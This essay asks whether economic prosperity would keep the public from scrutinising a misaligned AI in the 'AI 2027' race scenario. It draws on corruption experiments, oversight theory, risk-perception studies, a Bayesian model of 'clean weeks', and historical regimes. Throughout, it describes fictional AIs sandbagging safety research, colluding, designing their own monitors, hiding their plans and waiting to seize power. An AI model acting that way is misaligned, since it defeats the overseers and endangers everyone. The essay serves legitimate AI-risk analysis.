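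Barinas-Forero and Scartascini also conclude that corruption is harder to detect in a boom. That is plausible, but their game isn't good evidence for it. The citizens knew what a unit cost, so two units in good times proved theft just as surely as one unit in bad times. Citizens' expectations are better evidence of a false sense of security. In the preliminary results, they thought politicians were about 8 percentage points less likely to be corrupt in good times, when politicians were actually more likely to be.

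Politicians expected less punishment in good times. Those who had taken the money put the chance at 28.3%, compared with 34.6% in bad times. Barinas-Forero and Scartascini think this explains the extra corruption, but it can't explain much of it by itself, because honest politicians also expected less punishment in good times, 6.5% instead of 11%. Stealing therefore raised the expected chance of punishment by about 24 percentage points in bad times and 22 in good times. Since a punished politician lost 40 points, stealing added an expected loss of about 9 points in both cases, against a gain of 20. This calculation is rough, because the honest and dishonest politicians were not the same people.

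Perhaps the politicians felt less guilty in good times because even a cheated citizen received at least two units, which might have been all she got from an honest politician in bad times. Taking the money did twice as much harm in good times, since the citizen lost two units instead of one, but it still left her fairly comfortable.

### When the benefits keep rising

The Bogotá citizens reacted to shortfalls, which don't occur in the race ending. Agent-5 doesn't steal from the medicine budget, because the medicines help it gain people's trust. If Americans punish officials only when the benefits disappoint, they have no reason to do so before early 2030, when Consensus-1 wants the land they live on.

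Americans in 2028 would also find a shortfall much harder to recognise than the students did. A student who received two units in good times could work out that she should have had at least four, but nobody in 2028 knows how many diseases an honest superintelligence would have cured. People can only compare this year with last year, and by that standard Agent-5 is doing very well.

Officials could therefore have political cover even if voters forgave nothing and were as ready to punish wrongdoing as ever. Voters would not even have to be content, as long as they judged the government by what it delivered.

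The game also showed that distrustful citizens don't always make politicians behave. Among citizens who received the fewest units, those who had expected an honest politician punished 48% of the time, compared with only 26% for those who had expected a corrupt one. The Americans who despise OpenBrain in 2027 might similarly ignore one more piece of bad news about it, though they do react to such news in October.

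### Surveys and real elections

People condemn corruption more readily in hypothetical politicians than in real ones. *Survey vs Field* gives the main figures from the political scientist Trevor Incerti's 2020 meta-analysis of many experiments. In survey experiments, information about corruption lowered support for a politician by about 32 percentage points. In field experiments, where researchers gave such information to real voters before elections, the effect was about zero.

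Some of this gap may be due to weaknesses in the field experiments, since a voter who throws a leaflet away unread can't react to it. But the surveys have problems too. A respondent loses nothing by rejecting the corrupt candidate and may want to look principled. She also has little other information, while at a real election she might care more about abortion or taxes, or have always supported the mayor's party. Klašnja and colleagues add that real voters have to guess what other voters will do. Their own respondents punished corruption by 35 or 36 points, which is close to Incerti's average for surveys and probably far more than a real mayor would lose.

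Real voters sometimes punish corruption. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan studied Brazilian towns that the federal government had chosen at random for audits. When the auditors published evidence of corruption, mayors lost support, especially in towns with a local radio station to spread the news. In Mexico, information about corruption reduced both the incumbents' vote and turnout. Some disgusted voters stayed home, which put less pressure on whoever won.

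Klašnja and colleagues argue that surveys are more reliable for comparing one kind of corruption with another than for measuring the total penalty. That seems right, so jobs and good services probably do soften voters' reactions. But if the penalty at a real election is often close to zero, prosperity can't reduce it much. If the official in the earlier example would have lost only 1 point, instead of 6, by staying silent before the boom, Agent-5's medicines could add very little to the political cover he mostly already had.

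### An offence that nobody has discovered

Forgiving a known offence is different from failing to look for an unknown one. Nearly everyone in these studies had been a victim of corruption, believed it was going on, or had just read about it. A voter who forgives a mayor's bribes has weighed them against a new school and decided that the school is worth more. People in the race ending can't weigh Agent-5's plans against its medicines, because only the AIs know the plans. If people did know, the medicines would hardly tempt them, since Agent-5's successor is going to kill them anyway.

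The Bogotá students came closest to the position of Americans in 2028, because they often had to guess whether their politician was honest. They could pay to punish him but not to see his accounts, so the game can't show whether good times would have made them less likely to want to see them.

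## Whether contented people look for hidden dangers

Premise 4 is that contented people press less for scrutiny. Because Agent-5 hides its plans, this premise depends mostly on whether good times discourage people from looking for problems when nothing seems wrong.

### Waiting for complaints

McCubbins and Schwartz's *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) distinguished two ways for the US Congress to watch government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress uses audits, hearings and reports to inspect a sample of what agencies do, whether or not anyone has complained. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens, companies and campaign groups ways to complain and then waits to hear from them. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) describes fire-alarm oversight as what Congress does "when something goes really wrong".

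McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators had good reasons to prefer fire alarms. Patrols take a lot of time, and many of the violations they find have not hurt anyone whose vote the legislator wants. Someone who complains may be grateful to the legislator who deals with the complaint.

An actor that causes no visible harm never triggers oversight that relies on complaints. Until early 2030, hardly anyone in the race ending has a grievance against the AIs, apart from people who distrust them on principle. The economist Canice Prendergast studied a similar gap in complaints about bureaucrats. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) explains this gap by comparison with students, who complain to the professor when a teaching assistant marks them too low but not when the assistant marks them too high. Similarly, a displaced accountant who gets twice the support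 she expected is unlikely to write to her senator asking why.

People also complain less when complaining is harder, as *Going the Extra Mile* (2020) showed using the sudden relocation of a centre for complaints against the Chicago police. A drop in complaints after such a move is weak evidence of how the police are behaving. By 2029 the AIs have captured the media as well as the government, so a lack of complaints about the AIs would be similarly hard to interpret.

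Some people in the race ending do raise the alarm, and Cameron and Gordon's chapter helps explain why nobody responds. They describe research on judges who dissent to alert a higher court. A judge with extreme views may dissent so often that the higher court stops paying attention. The safety researchers of 2028 have this problem because they have predicted one disaster after another. Cameron and Gordon also argue that a politician's warning about a rival is useful to voters only if they can check it with almost no effort, since otherwise the rival can call it fake. The evidence against Agent-5 in December 2027 includes a tendency to play down arguments for actions that would go against its interests, which an ordinary voter would have no way to check.

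Congress also looks for problems before anyone reports them. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin, 2023) found that Congress oversees the executive branch much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. An inquiry into Agent-5 might therefore have begun without a scandal.

The one big discovery in *AI 2027* comes from a kind of police patrol. In September 2027, when Agent-4 has harmed nobody, Agent-3 is testing it and finds that it does better at some safety research when random noise is added to its workings, as if it had been using some of its intelligence to do the work badly. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover surprisingly often. The researchers base their memo on these tests, and the public becomes alarmed only after somebody leaks it.

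Two months later the patrol is useless because Agents 2 and 3 are too weak to follow what Agent-5 is doing, Agent-4 is colluding with it, and Agent-5 has designed much of the monitoring system itself. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) mentions scholars who assume that expert bureaucrats will always use their expertise to mislead legislators, so that handing power to them amounts to giving it up. This assumption fits Agent-5 well, though it is too pessimistic about most bureaucrats. The monitoring fails while much of the public is still hostile, so public contentment can't be the reason it fails.

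### Calm and habit

Affective intelligence theory, which the political scientists George Marcus, Russell Neuman and Michael MacKuen set out in a 2000 book, gives a more general reason to expect contented people to stop looking for hidden dangers. They argue that people have two emotional systems for dealing with politics. With the first, people feel calm or enthusiastic as long as things go as expected, and they act out of habit, for example by voting for their usual party. The second responds to threats and anything unfamiliar by making people anxious, and they then stop relying on habit and look for information.

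The main evidence came from surveys of American voters in presidential elections. People who felt anxious about their own party's candidate relied less on party loyalty and more on the candidates' policies and personal qualities. Ted Brader later tested the idea in Massachusetts with campaign advertisements that used the same words but different music and images. Uplifting advertisements strengthened viewers' existing loyalties, while frightening ones made them more open to new information.

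If Marcus and his colleagues' theory is right, a contented public in 2028 would carry on as usual. But the theory doesn't clearly predict that the public would be calm in the first place. Unfamiliar things can also set off the watchful system, and in mid-2028 people are losing their jobs to a superintelligence while new inventions arrive every week. The theory would predict calm only if people got used to all this very quickly or trusted whoever was managing it.

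Jonathan Ladd and Gabriel Lenz reanalysed the election surveys in 2008 and argued that people's political preferences might have caused the emotions they reported. For example, a Democrat who has already turned against the Democratic candidate may tell an interviewer that he makes her anxious, even though anxiety did not cause her to reconsider. Marcus and his colleagues disputed this reanalysis, and the surveys alone probably can't settle the matter. Brader's experiment avoids this problem because he randomly chose who saw the frightening advertisements.

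In *Anxious Politics* (2015), Bethany Albertson and Shana Gadarian found that anxious people look for more information but pay particular attention to threatening news. Anxious people also put more trust in those who seem able to protect them, such as medical experts during a disease outbreak.

Fear can give Agent-5 more power, because it looks like the best protector anyone has ever had. In 2028, during the contented years, it persuades American military leaders that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, and promises weapons that can resist them. The frightened generals put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop and bring Agent-5 into the military faster. An anxious public might have investigated Agent-5, but it might also have asked Agent-5 for help.

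### Benefits that make a technology look safer

People might also stop looking because Agent-5's benefits make it seem less dangerous. People who think a technology is very beneficial usually also think it is safe, even though little can be inferred about a technology's risks from its benefits. If anything, greater benefits should tend to come with greater risks, since people have no reason to put up with something that is both dangerous and useless.

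*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) proposed that people judge something's risks and benefits from a single overall feeling about it. Someone who likes nuclear power would rate its benefits high and its risks low without considering each separately. In the first experiment, 54 Australian students rated 23 items, including cars, pesticides and solar power. Some had about five seconds for each rating and others had as long as they liked. For most items, the students with limited time tended more strongly to pair high benefit with low risk, as one would expect if they were relying on a quick feeling.

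The second experiment is closer to the case of Agent-5. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated the technologies again. Each student's texts made only one kind of point, for example that the benefits were high or the risks low. The high-benefit text about nuclear power said the technology could contribute greatly to the country's "economic development and prosperity", and made no claim about safety.

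On average, students who read about high benefits lowered their estimates of the risk. Students who read that nuclear power was safe also raised their average rating of its benefits, from 5.25 to 6.02.

Individual students' ratings were much less consistent than the averages. The texts moved the targeted rating in the intended direction only about half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%. Evidently, many people can hear good news about a technology without deciding it is safer.

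In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about a technology's high benefits lowered its perceived risk by 0.62 points on the ten-point scale, but reading about low benefits did not raise it. If the same were true of Agent-5, a boom could make it look safer, but the end of the boom would not necessarily make people suspicious again.

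Efendic and colleagues also asked the American participants how pleasant they were feeling. Changes in perceived risk and perceived benefit were more closely linked among those in a better mood. This suggests that contented people might be especially likely to let good news about benefits reassure them about danger. The evidence is thin, though, because few participants were in a bad mood, and an earlier experiment found that putting people in a bad mood also strengthened the link. Efendic and colleagues add that nobody has shown that feelings cause the effect. Participants may just have read "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good".

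Recent studies of AI partly fit this pattern. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) found that AI experts and members of the public who saw more benefit in AI also saw less risk. In both groups, perceived benefits affected people's overall opinion of AI more than perceived risks did. Perceived risks had even less effect on the opinions of the experts, who are best placed to notice a hidden danger.

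An experiment with 2,142 Americans gives the idea less support. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave some participants a text about how AI saves energy and others a text about how much energy it uses. The text about saving energy raised people's opinion of AI's effect on the environment by about 20 points on a scale from −100 to 100, but did not significantly change what they expected AI to do to their own lives, their work or humanity. The text about energy use, however, lowered expectations for humanity by about 10 points.

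Support for regulating AI companies fell by about 4 points after good news. The abstract reports this as an effect of the news, but the fall is too small to rule out chance at the usual standard. The positive text was mostly about saving energy in buildings, so it may have been too narrow to change anyone's mind about AI in general. A benefit like a cure for a parent's cancer would presumably have a larger effect.

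Prosperity could also remove the harms that worry people most. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which 10,800 people read headlines about AI. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones. By late 2029 in the race ending, lost income and poverty have been dealt with, which leaves the existential danger that people worried about less to begin with.

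So far, greater use of AI has not reassured Americans, though few of them have gained much from it. Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* shows concern about AI's risks rising in every age group between 2020 and 2026.

### Investors in a boom

Investors face a similar problem when some companies hide losses. Paul Povel, Rajdeep Singh and Andrew Winton modeled this in their 2007 article *Booms, Busts, and Fraud*. In the model, good and bad companies both want money from investors. Every company publishes a report, and a bad company can falsify its report to look good. Investors can trust the report or pay to investigate the company further.

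An example with invented numbers shows why investors check less in good times. Suppose investigating a company costs an investor $2 and backing a bad one loses her $40. In ordinary times, perhaps 20% of the companies with good reports are bad, so an investigation saves her $8 on average and she pays for it. In a boom, perhaps only 4% are bad, so she trusts the report because an investigation would save her only $1.60 on average, less than the $2 it costs.

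Povel and his colleagues expect the most fraud in fairly good times, when investors investigate mainly the companies with poor reports and a bad company can avoid an investigation by faking a good one. In bad times, investors would investigate the company anyway and probably discover the fraud. In an extraordinary boom, they will give money even to companies with poor reports, so there is less reason to fake anything. The researchers expect the fraud to come to light in the bust that follows.

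Tracy Yue Wang, Winton and Xiaoyun Yu found this pattern in a 2010 study of American companies selling shares to the public for the first time. Companies were more likely to commit fraud when investors were optimistic about their industry, but less likely when investors were extremely optimistic. Weaker monitoring by investors and executives' short-term pay were both part of the reason. Researchers can only observe detected frauds, so the results depend on how well the study's statistical method separates the chance of committing fraud from the chance of getting caught.

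The investors in the model sensibly relax in a boom because most companies really are sound. The boom of 2028 gives people no comparable evidence about Agent-5, because they are not picking one AI from a large group that has mostly turned out to be honest.

The stakes are also far higher than the $40 the investor can lose. Suppose that checking Agent-5 properly requires a three-month pause, which at 40% growth would mean losing about 9% of a year's output. Suppose also, very conservatively, that human extinction is only as bad as losing 100 years' output. The check is then worth making if it has more than about a 0.1% chance of preventing extinction. A public that reasoned like the investors in the model would keep checking throughout the boom, unless it was almost certain that Agent-5 was safe or that the check wouldn't work.

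But individual voters have less reason to check than the public as a whole. As Cameron and Gordon note, a citizen who finds out what politicians are doing helps everyone else, and the others can leave the work to her. If everyone leaves it to someone else, nobody finds out. This is also true in bad times, but then more people are angry enough to make the effort.

### Bernard Madoff's satisfied clients

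The American financier Bernard Madoff hid a fraud for many years from clients who were very pleased with him. He told them he was buying shares and using options to limit losses, but he was running a Ponzi scheme, paying clients who withdrew money with other clients' deposits. Their accounts showed steady gains of around 10% a year, with hardly a losing month. When the scheme collapsed in December 2008, clients believed they had about $65 billion.

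Madoff's clients were nearly useless as a source of warning. Each had a statement showing a healthy profit, and anyone who asked for money back received it. A client who tested Madoff by making a withdrawal would have been reassured, because a Ponzi scheme pays withdrawals until it runs out of money.

Some people did raise doubts. Harry Markopolos, who worked for a rival investment firm in Boston, tried to reproduce Madoff's results and concluded that they were impossible, partly because the market did not have enough options for Madoff to be doing what he claimed. In 2000 Markopolos first took his analysis to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, and in 2005 he sent it a document listing about 30 warning signs. *Barron's* and a hedge fund newsletter both published sceptical articles in 2001. The French bank Société Générale looked into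 Madoff in 2003 and put him on an internal blacklist, which protected the bank but not his other clients.

The SEC's inspector general later counted six substantial complaints about Madoff, three examinations and two investigations over 16 years. The investigators caught Madoff in contradictions but accepted his explanations, and never checked with an independent party whether his trades had taken place. In 2006 he gave them his account number at the central clearing house. He later said he had assumed they would call the clearing house and it would all be over, but nobody followed up.

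Madoff's case supports the idea that satisfied people don't look for hidden dangers, but gives less support to the idea that a booming economy stops people from looking. His fraud survived the slump of 2000 to 2002, when the American stock market lost nearly half its value. His clients remained content with him during the slump, and the steady gains he reported probably made him more attractive.

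Bernie Madoff's fraud came to light only in the financial crisis. In late 2008, clients who were losing money on other investments asked him for about $7 billion, and he didn't have it. By then Harry Markopolos had been warning the SEC about him for eight years. A rush of withdrawals wouldn't expose Agent-5 in the same way, because it actually produces the wealth it distributes.

### Fifty-two clean weeks

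A Madoff client who had received every payment for ten years might have taken this as strong evidence that Madoff was honest. In *AI 2027*, people make a similar inference about Consensus-1 in 2029, growing more confident with "every week that goes by with no dramatic AI treachery". The Oversight Committee had already reasoned this way about Agent-5 in November 2027, when nothing bad had happened since it last decided things were probably fine.

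How much a clean week should reassure anyone depends on how a misaligned AI would behave. Let *p* be the chance, at the start, that the AI is misaligned, and let *s* be the chance that a misaligned AI would visibly slip in any given week. Assume that an AI with the intended goals never appears to slip. After *n* weeks with no slip, the chance that the AI is misaligned is

*p*(1 − *s*)^*n* / [*p*(1 − *s*)^*n* + (1 − *p*)].

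Suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI is misaligned (*p*), and that a misaligned AI has a 5% chance of slipping each week (*s*). A misaligned AI would then have about a 7% chance of getting through 52 weeks without slipping. After a clean year, the chance that this AI is misaligned falls from 20% to about 1.7%, and people are right to relax a good deal.

If a misaligned AI would behave perfectly until it was ready to strike, *s* is zero. People would then see a clean year whether or not the AI was misaligned, so the chance that it was misaligned would stay at 20%, even after a clean decade.

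In practice, people would not know which kind of misaligned AI they were dealing with. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that the AI is misaligned and careless, and a 10% chance that it is misaligned and perfectly careful. A clean year almost rules out the careless AI but doesn't change how likely the careful one is relative to a safe one. The total chance of misalignment falls from 20% to about 12%, and no number of further clean weeks can bring it below about 11%.

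| How a misaligned AI would behave | Chance of misalignment after 52 clean weeks |
|---|---|
| Slips in 5% of weeks, and people always notice | 1.7% |
| Equally likely to be careless, as above, or perfectly careful | 12% |
| Slips in 5% of weeks, but people notice one slip in ten | 16% |
| Behaves perfectly until it is ready | 20% |

The row where people notice only one slip in ten is the most relevant to contentment. A clean week is good evidence only if somebody would have noticed a slip. If contented people stop looking, each clean week should reassure them less than it did when they were suspicious, but they are likely to give it the same weight as before.

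The scenario's AIs are close to perfectly careful. Agent-4 slips, but after the committee votes to keep using it, it acts more cautiously to avoid proving its critics right. Consensus-1 waits longer than most humans would expect before turning on them, because it can improve its chances by gathering more power. Madoff's clients had slightly better evidence of danger than the public of 2029, since a Ponzi scheme may run out of money at any time.

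### The same boom in the other ending

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* has much the same boom under safe AIs, with cures for many diseases and an end to poverty in 2029, so weeks of growing prosperity are not necessarily a better sign of safety than weeks in which nothing happens.

If a misaligned superintelligence is just as likely to produce a boom as a safe one is, seeing the boom should not change anyone's 20% estimate of misalignment. Some misaligned AIs might not bother to make people rich. If 80% of them would, and every safe one would, the boom lowers the chance of misalignment only from 20% to about 17%.

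The evidence that distinguishes the two endings is inside the AIs. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain goes back to models that reason in English, so its researchers can read their thoughts and check them for deception. In the race ending, nobody can read Agent-5's thoughts. A contented citizen would have no reason to ask about this difference unless somebody told her it mattered.

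## Governments that prosperity protected from scrutiny

Several governments stayed popular during economic booms even though people knew, or could have found out, that something was badly wrong. Examples include Germany after 1933, Brazil around 1970, Peru in the 1990s, Russia in the 2000s and China since then. All five governments also suppressed criticism through censors, police or bribed television stations, so people may have kept quiet for reasons that had little to do with prosperity.

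### Performance legitimacy

A government has performance legitimacy when its people accept it because it delivers results, not because of how it came to power. In *The Third Wave*, his 1991 book on new democracies, the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that authoritarian governments came to depend on it almost entirely. Democracies need results too, but their voters can remove a failing government and still support the democratic system. In the last years of Franco's dictatorship in Spain, unemployment averaged about 3% and economic growth about 7%. In the first years of democracy, unemployment rose to 20% and growth fell below 2%, yet the share of Spaniards who thought democracy was the best system for their country rose from 77% in 1978 to 85% in 1983.

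A dictator who fails has no such protection. Huntington's article *Democracy Third Wave*, from the same year, listed economic and military failure among the main reasons so many dictatorships had recently fallen.

Huntington's dilemma is that success can also weaken a dictator. A general who seizes power to defeat guerrillas has no obvious reason to stay in power once he has defeated them. Growth also gives a country more educated people and a larger middle class, who tend to want a say in how it is run. For this reason Huntington counted the worldwide boom of the 1960s among the causes of later democratisation.

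The political scientist Andrew Nathan sees a similar problem in surveys of 14 Asian countries between 2001 and 2016, which Democracy Digest's *Dictators’ dual dilemma* (2020) summarises. People see a government as more legitimate when it performs well. But according to The Strategist's *The dictator’s two dilemmas*, people with traditional values also saw their government as more legitimate in all but two of the countries, and the modernisation that produces good results erodes those values.

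Agent-5 depends on performance even more than a dictator does, since nobody elected it and it leads no party or army of followers. Success might have weakened it too, because generals give it military power for the arms race with China, and the peace deal of 2029 removes that reason. But by then humans can't take the power back. A new middle class also has too little time to form, since that takes decades and the contented years in the race ending last less than three.

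Legitimacy is only one of the things that keep dictators in office. *The three pillars of stability* (Gerschewski, 2013) also lists repression and co-optation, which means giving potential opponents a stake in the government. All three are present in the cases below.

### Germany after 1933

The German economy grew by about 8% a year between 1933 and 1938. Unemployment fell from 6 million in January 1933, when Hitler became chancellor, to 2.5 million in the summer of 1934. His government hid its plans for war and, until 1935, much of its rearmament, but not its repression. Newspapers reported the opening of the Dachau concentration camp, and in July 1934 Hitler publicly defended the murder of storm trooper leaders and prominent conservatives.

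Voigtländer and Voth (2026), in *Highway to Hitler*, tested whether one visible achievement, the building of the motorways, increased support for the Nazis. They compared how more than 3,000 towns and cities voted in the November 1933 election, in which the Nazi Party was the only party standing, and in the August 1934 referendum on making Hitler president as well as chancellor. Large-scale motorway construction began between the two votes.

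Support for the Nazi regime rose more in towns close to the new roads than elsewhere. Voigtländer and Voth estimate that the construction won over between 8% and 17% of the voters there who had opposed the Nazis. That rate is high for this kind of research, but only about one voter in ten officially opposed Hitler in 1934, so it was one or two voters in every hundred.

The Nazis might have built the roads where their support was already growing. To check, Voigtländer and Voth worked out the cheapest routes between the cities the motorways were to connect, given the hills and rivers in the way, and used those routes to predict where the motorways would be built. They got much the same result. They found no consistent pattern of this kind near railways or rivers.

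The roads had done very little for the people living near them. No stretch was open to traffic by August 1934, and unemployment fell about as fast in distant towns as in nearby ones. Construction employed 59,000 men that month. Many of them lived in barracks on low wages, and some painted anti-Nazi slogans on the lorries. Stretches that the government had approved but not yet started had about the same effect on voting as stretches under construction.

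The roads' effect seems to have depended on propaganda. The propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, presented them as proof that the Nazis were ending the slump, although a recovery had begun before the roadbuilding. The roads had a negligible effect where people had no radio reception. Their effect was much larger in German states whose governments had kept collapsing in the 1920s, perhaps because a government that got something done especially impressed people there.

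The German case is quite similar to December 2027 in the race ending, when politics has become calmer and Americans are optimistic, although most of the benefits have yet to arrive. A public can evidently give a government credit for prosperity it has only heard about. But the Germans heard about it on state-controlled radio, and the American government of 2027 has no such monopoly on broadcasting.

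The number of "yes" votes is poor evidence of what Germans thought, because storm troopers stood at the polling booths in November 1933 and officials pressed people to vote openly. Voigtländer and Voth rely instead on the "no" votes. In August 1934, 24% of voters in Aachen voted no, compared with 4.6% in Nuremberg. A government able to build motorways may also have looked more dangerous to oppose, and the voting figures can't fully separate that fear from approval.

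Better evidence of approval comes from people who had less reason to flatter Hitler. VoxEU's *Nazi pork and popularity* notes that within a few years both opposition groups and the regime's security service were reporting that the government was very popular. In the early 1950s, pollsters asked West Germans when Germany had been best off. According to Huntington, 42% chose the Third Reich and 2% chose the new Federal Republic.

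Historians disagree about how much of this loyalty came from material benefits. In *Hitler's Beneficiaries*, first published in German in 2005, Götz Aly argued that the regime bribed ordinary Germans. It spared most workers heavy wartime taxes, paid soldiers' families generously and handed out goods stolen from Jews and from occupied countries. Aly calculated that these victims supplied around 70% of Germany's wartime revenue. Adam Tooze objected that this left out most of the government's borrowing, which came from Germans' own savings. Including it lowers the victims' share to roughly a quarter.

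In *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), Tooze also showed how little of the recovery reached consumers. Military spending rose from about 1% of national income in 1933 to nearly 20% in 1938. About 340,000 Germans paid into a savings scheme for a Volkswagen, but none received one from the Nazis.

Tooze makes the stronger case about who paid for the war, but that doesn't settle how Germans felt. A family whose bank had quietly lent its savings to the government would not have noticed that it was paying for the war. And a man who had found work after three years without it could think his life had improved even if he didn't own a car.

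Prosperity, or the promise of it, probably made Hitler's support larger and more sincere, but it is much less likely to explain the lack of scrutiny. By the summer of 1933 the Nazis had banned every other party and broken the trade unions, so even Germans who were poor and angry had no party or union through which to demand an inquiry into the camps.

### Brazil's boom of 1968–1973

Brazil's military government had its greatest economic success during its harshest repression. In December 1968 it closed Congress, suspended habeas corpus for political crimes and tightened censorship. Over the next five years the economy grew by about 11% a year, and the security forces routinely tortured suspected opponents. A national truth commission later named 434 people whom the state had killed or made disappear between 1946 and 1988, most of them under the dictatorship.

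Brazil's boom benefited ordinary people much less than the one in the race ending. The richest tenth of Brazilians increased their share of income from about 40% in 1960 to about 47% in 1970. General Emílio Médici, president from 1969 to 1974, reportedly said that the economy was doing well but the people were not.

Médici still seems to have been popular. An Ibope poll reportedly put his approval at 82% in 1971. But in the congressional elections of November 1970, about 30% of voters left their ballots blank or spoiled them, and the official opposition struggled to campaign at all. Voters who told a pollster they approved of Médici but spoiled their ballots in private may well have been afraid to criticize him openly.

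Barbara Geddes and John Zaller found evidence that the government's messages mattered too. In a 1989 article, they analysed a survey of Brazilians from the early 1970s and found that support for the regime was strongest among people who followed politics moderately closely. People who hardly followed politics had not absorbed the official message, and those who followed it very closely were better able to resist it. Prosperity alone does not readily explain this pattern.

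The government also hid dangers that people would have wanted to know about. In 1971 an epidemic of meningitis began in the poor outskirts of São Paulo. Doctors could see it spreading, but censors kept it largely out of the newspapers until 1974, and mass vaccination came only in 1975. A contented mother in a new flat would have been as keen as a poor mother to hear about a deadly disease in the city, but she didn't ask because nobody had told her about it.

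Brazil's 1974 congressional elections give a rough idea of how much censorship had helped the government. A new president, Ernesto Geisel, let opposition candidates campaign on television, and they won 16 of the 22 Senate seats at stake, even though the economy grew by about 8% that year. But inflation had roughly doubled, and Rosas and Manzetti's later work across Latin America suggests that voters mind inflation more than they value growth, so television can't fully explain the result.

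Brazil is therefore weak evidence that shared wealth silences people. Many Brazilians who kept quiet had received little of the wealth, and the police are a better explanation for their silence. Prosperity is a more plausible explanation for the silence of the middle class, which was buying its first cars and flats.

### Fujimori's Peru

When Alberto Fujimori became president of Peru in 1990, prices were rising by more than 7,000% a year and Shining Path guerrillas were fighting a war that killed about 69,000 people in all. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) reports that inflation had fallen to 10.5% by 1995. The economy, which had shrunk by an average of 1.2% a year in the 1980s, grew by 4% a year from 1991 to 2000.

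Fujimori's most popular attack on scrutiny came before most of this. In April 1992 he closed Congress and suspended the constitution, with the army behind him. Polls in Lima by the firm Apoyo found that about 70% of people approved of the closure, and his own approval jumped from 53% to 81%. The economy was not booming at the time, as prices had more than doubled in 1991 and output shrank slightly in 1992. The police did not capture the leader of the Shining Path until that September, and people were frightened. They also despised Congress and the courts. Relief that hyperinflation had ended may also have helped him.

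The boom came later, with growth passing 10% in 1994, and Fujimori easily won re-election in 1995. Soon afterwards Congress gave an amnesty to soldiers and police who had committed crimes in the war, including members of a death squad. Polls found that a large majority of Peruvians opposed it. These voters liked Fujimori's results but also wanted the killers held to account, and he ignored them without suffering much for it. This is a clear case of political cover, and it did not require the public to lose interest in the crimes.

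Meanwhile Fujimori's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, was bribing the institutions that might have exposed the government. He kept receipts and filmed the meetings so that he could blackmail his partners. McMillan and Zoido used these records, which cover 1998 to 2000, to work out how much he paid each institution.

| Institution | Approximate bribes per month |
|---|---|
| Judges | $250,000 (partly a guess, because records are missing) |
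| Politicians | Less than $300,000 |
| Television channels | More than $3 million |

Montesinos could bribe politicians cheaply because he had many to choose from. Fujimori's party had won 51 of the 120 seats in 2000 and needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to switch parties, so none of them could hold out for more, and paid five others to stay in their parties and inform on their colleagues. Each television channel could demand a high price, because one honest channel with a large audience could expose everything.

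McMillan and Zoido also give a reason why broadcasting matters more than private knowledge. A citizen who learns of a crime gains little by protesting alone. She needs to know that others have heard of it, and that they know she has too. A broadcast tells everyone at once. They write the value of control to Montesinos as *V*(*M*, *J*), where *M* is 1 if he controls the media and 0 if he doesn't, and *J* is the same for judges. They argue that

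*V*(1, 1) > *V*(1, 0) > 0, and *V*(0, 1) = 0.

Controlling the judges helped him only when he also controlled the media.

Events bore this out in September 2000, when an opposition politician obtained a tape of Montesinos paying a congressman to change sides. Channel N, a small cable station that Montesinos had not bribed, showed it repeatedly, and then the bigger channels did too. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax. Many Peruvians had already suspected that the government was corrupt, but now they had proof and knew that everybody else had seen it.

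Peru's case doesn't show whether a prosperous public would have ignored the tape, because the economy had stalled by then, shrinking slightly in 1998 and barely growing in 1999. The records also begin only in 1998, so they don't show whether Montesinos paid television channels less in the good years, when Fujimori's results might have made favorable coverage less necessary.

In the race ending, Agent-5 has less control of the news in December 2027 than Montesinos had in 1999. The *New York Times* published the leaked memo only two months earlier, and the newspaper reaches far more people than Channel N did. But it has nothing like the videos Montesinos made of himself committing his crimes. The evidence against Agent-5 is that it tends to play down certain arguments.

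### Russia in the 2000s

Rising oil prices helped the Russian economy grow by about 7% a year from 1999 to 2008. The poverty rate fell from about 29% in 2000 to about 13% in 2008. Vladimir Putin's approval rating was rarely much below 65% in polls by the independent Levada Center and its predecessor, and it reached 88% in September 2008.

Daniel Treisman's 2011 study of presidential popularity in Russia found that approval of both Putin and his unpopular predecessor, Boris Yeltsin, largely followed Russians' opinion of the economy, much as it does in established democracies. The prosperous years under Putin therefore explain much of the difference between the two men's ratings. This is stronger evidence of prosperity's effect than anything from Germany or Brazil, because the polls were frequent and independent, and they covered both good and bad times.

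However, Putin's approval first rose because of a security crisis. It went from 31% in August 1999, when he became prime minister, to more than 80% in January 2000. Between those months, bombs in apartment buildings killed about 300 people and he began a war in Chechnya. The economic recovery had started, but few Russians can have felt much richer after five months.

Television could also affect whom people credited for the economy. Arturas Rozenas and Denis Stukal studied thousands of news reports on Russia's largest state channel and found that it reported bad economic news but blamed it on foreign countries and outside forces, while crediting good news to Putin and his government. Viewers who judged Putin by economic results were therefore relying partly on the channel's account of what caused them.

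Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya compared places that could and couldn't receive NTV, the only national channel independent of the government, before Russia's parliamentary election of December 1999. They estimated that access to NTV reduced the main pro-government party's vote share by about 9 percentage points. NTV also criticised Putin fiercely in August 2000, when the submarine *Kursk* sank with 118 men and the navy gave misleading accounts of the sinking. Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, took over NTV the following April.

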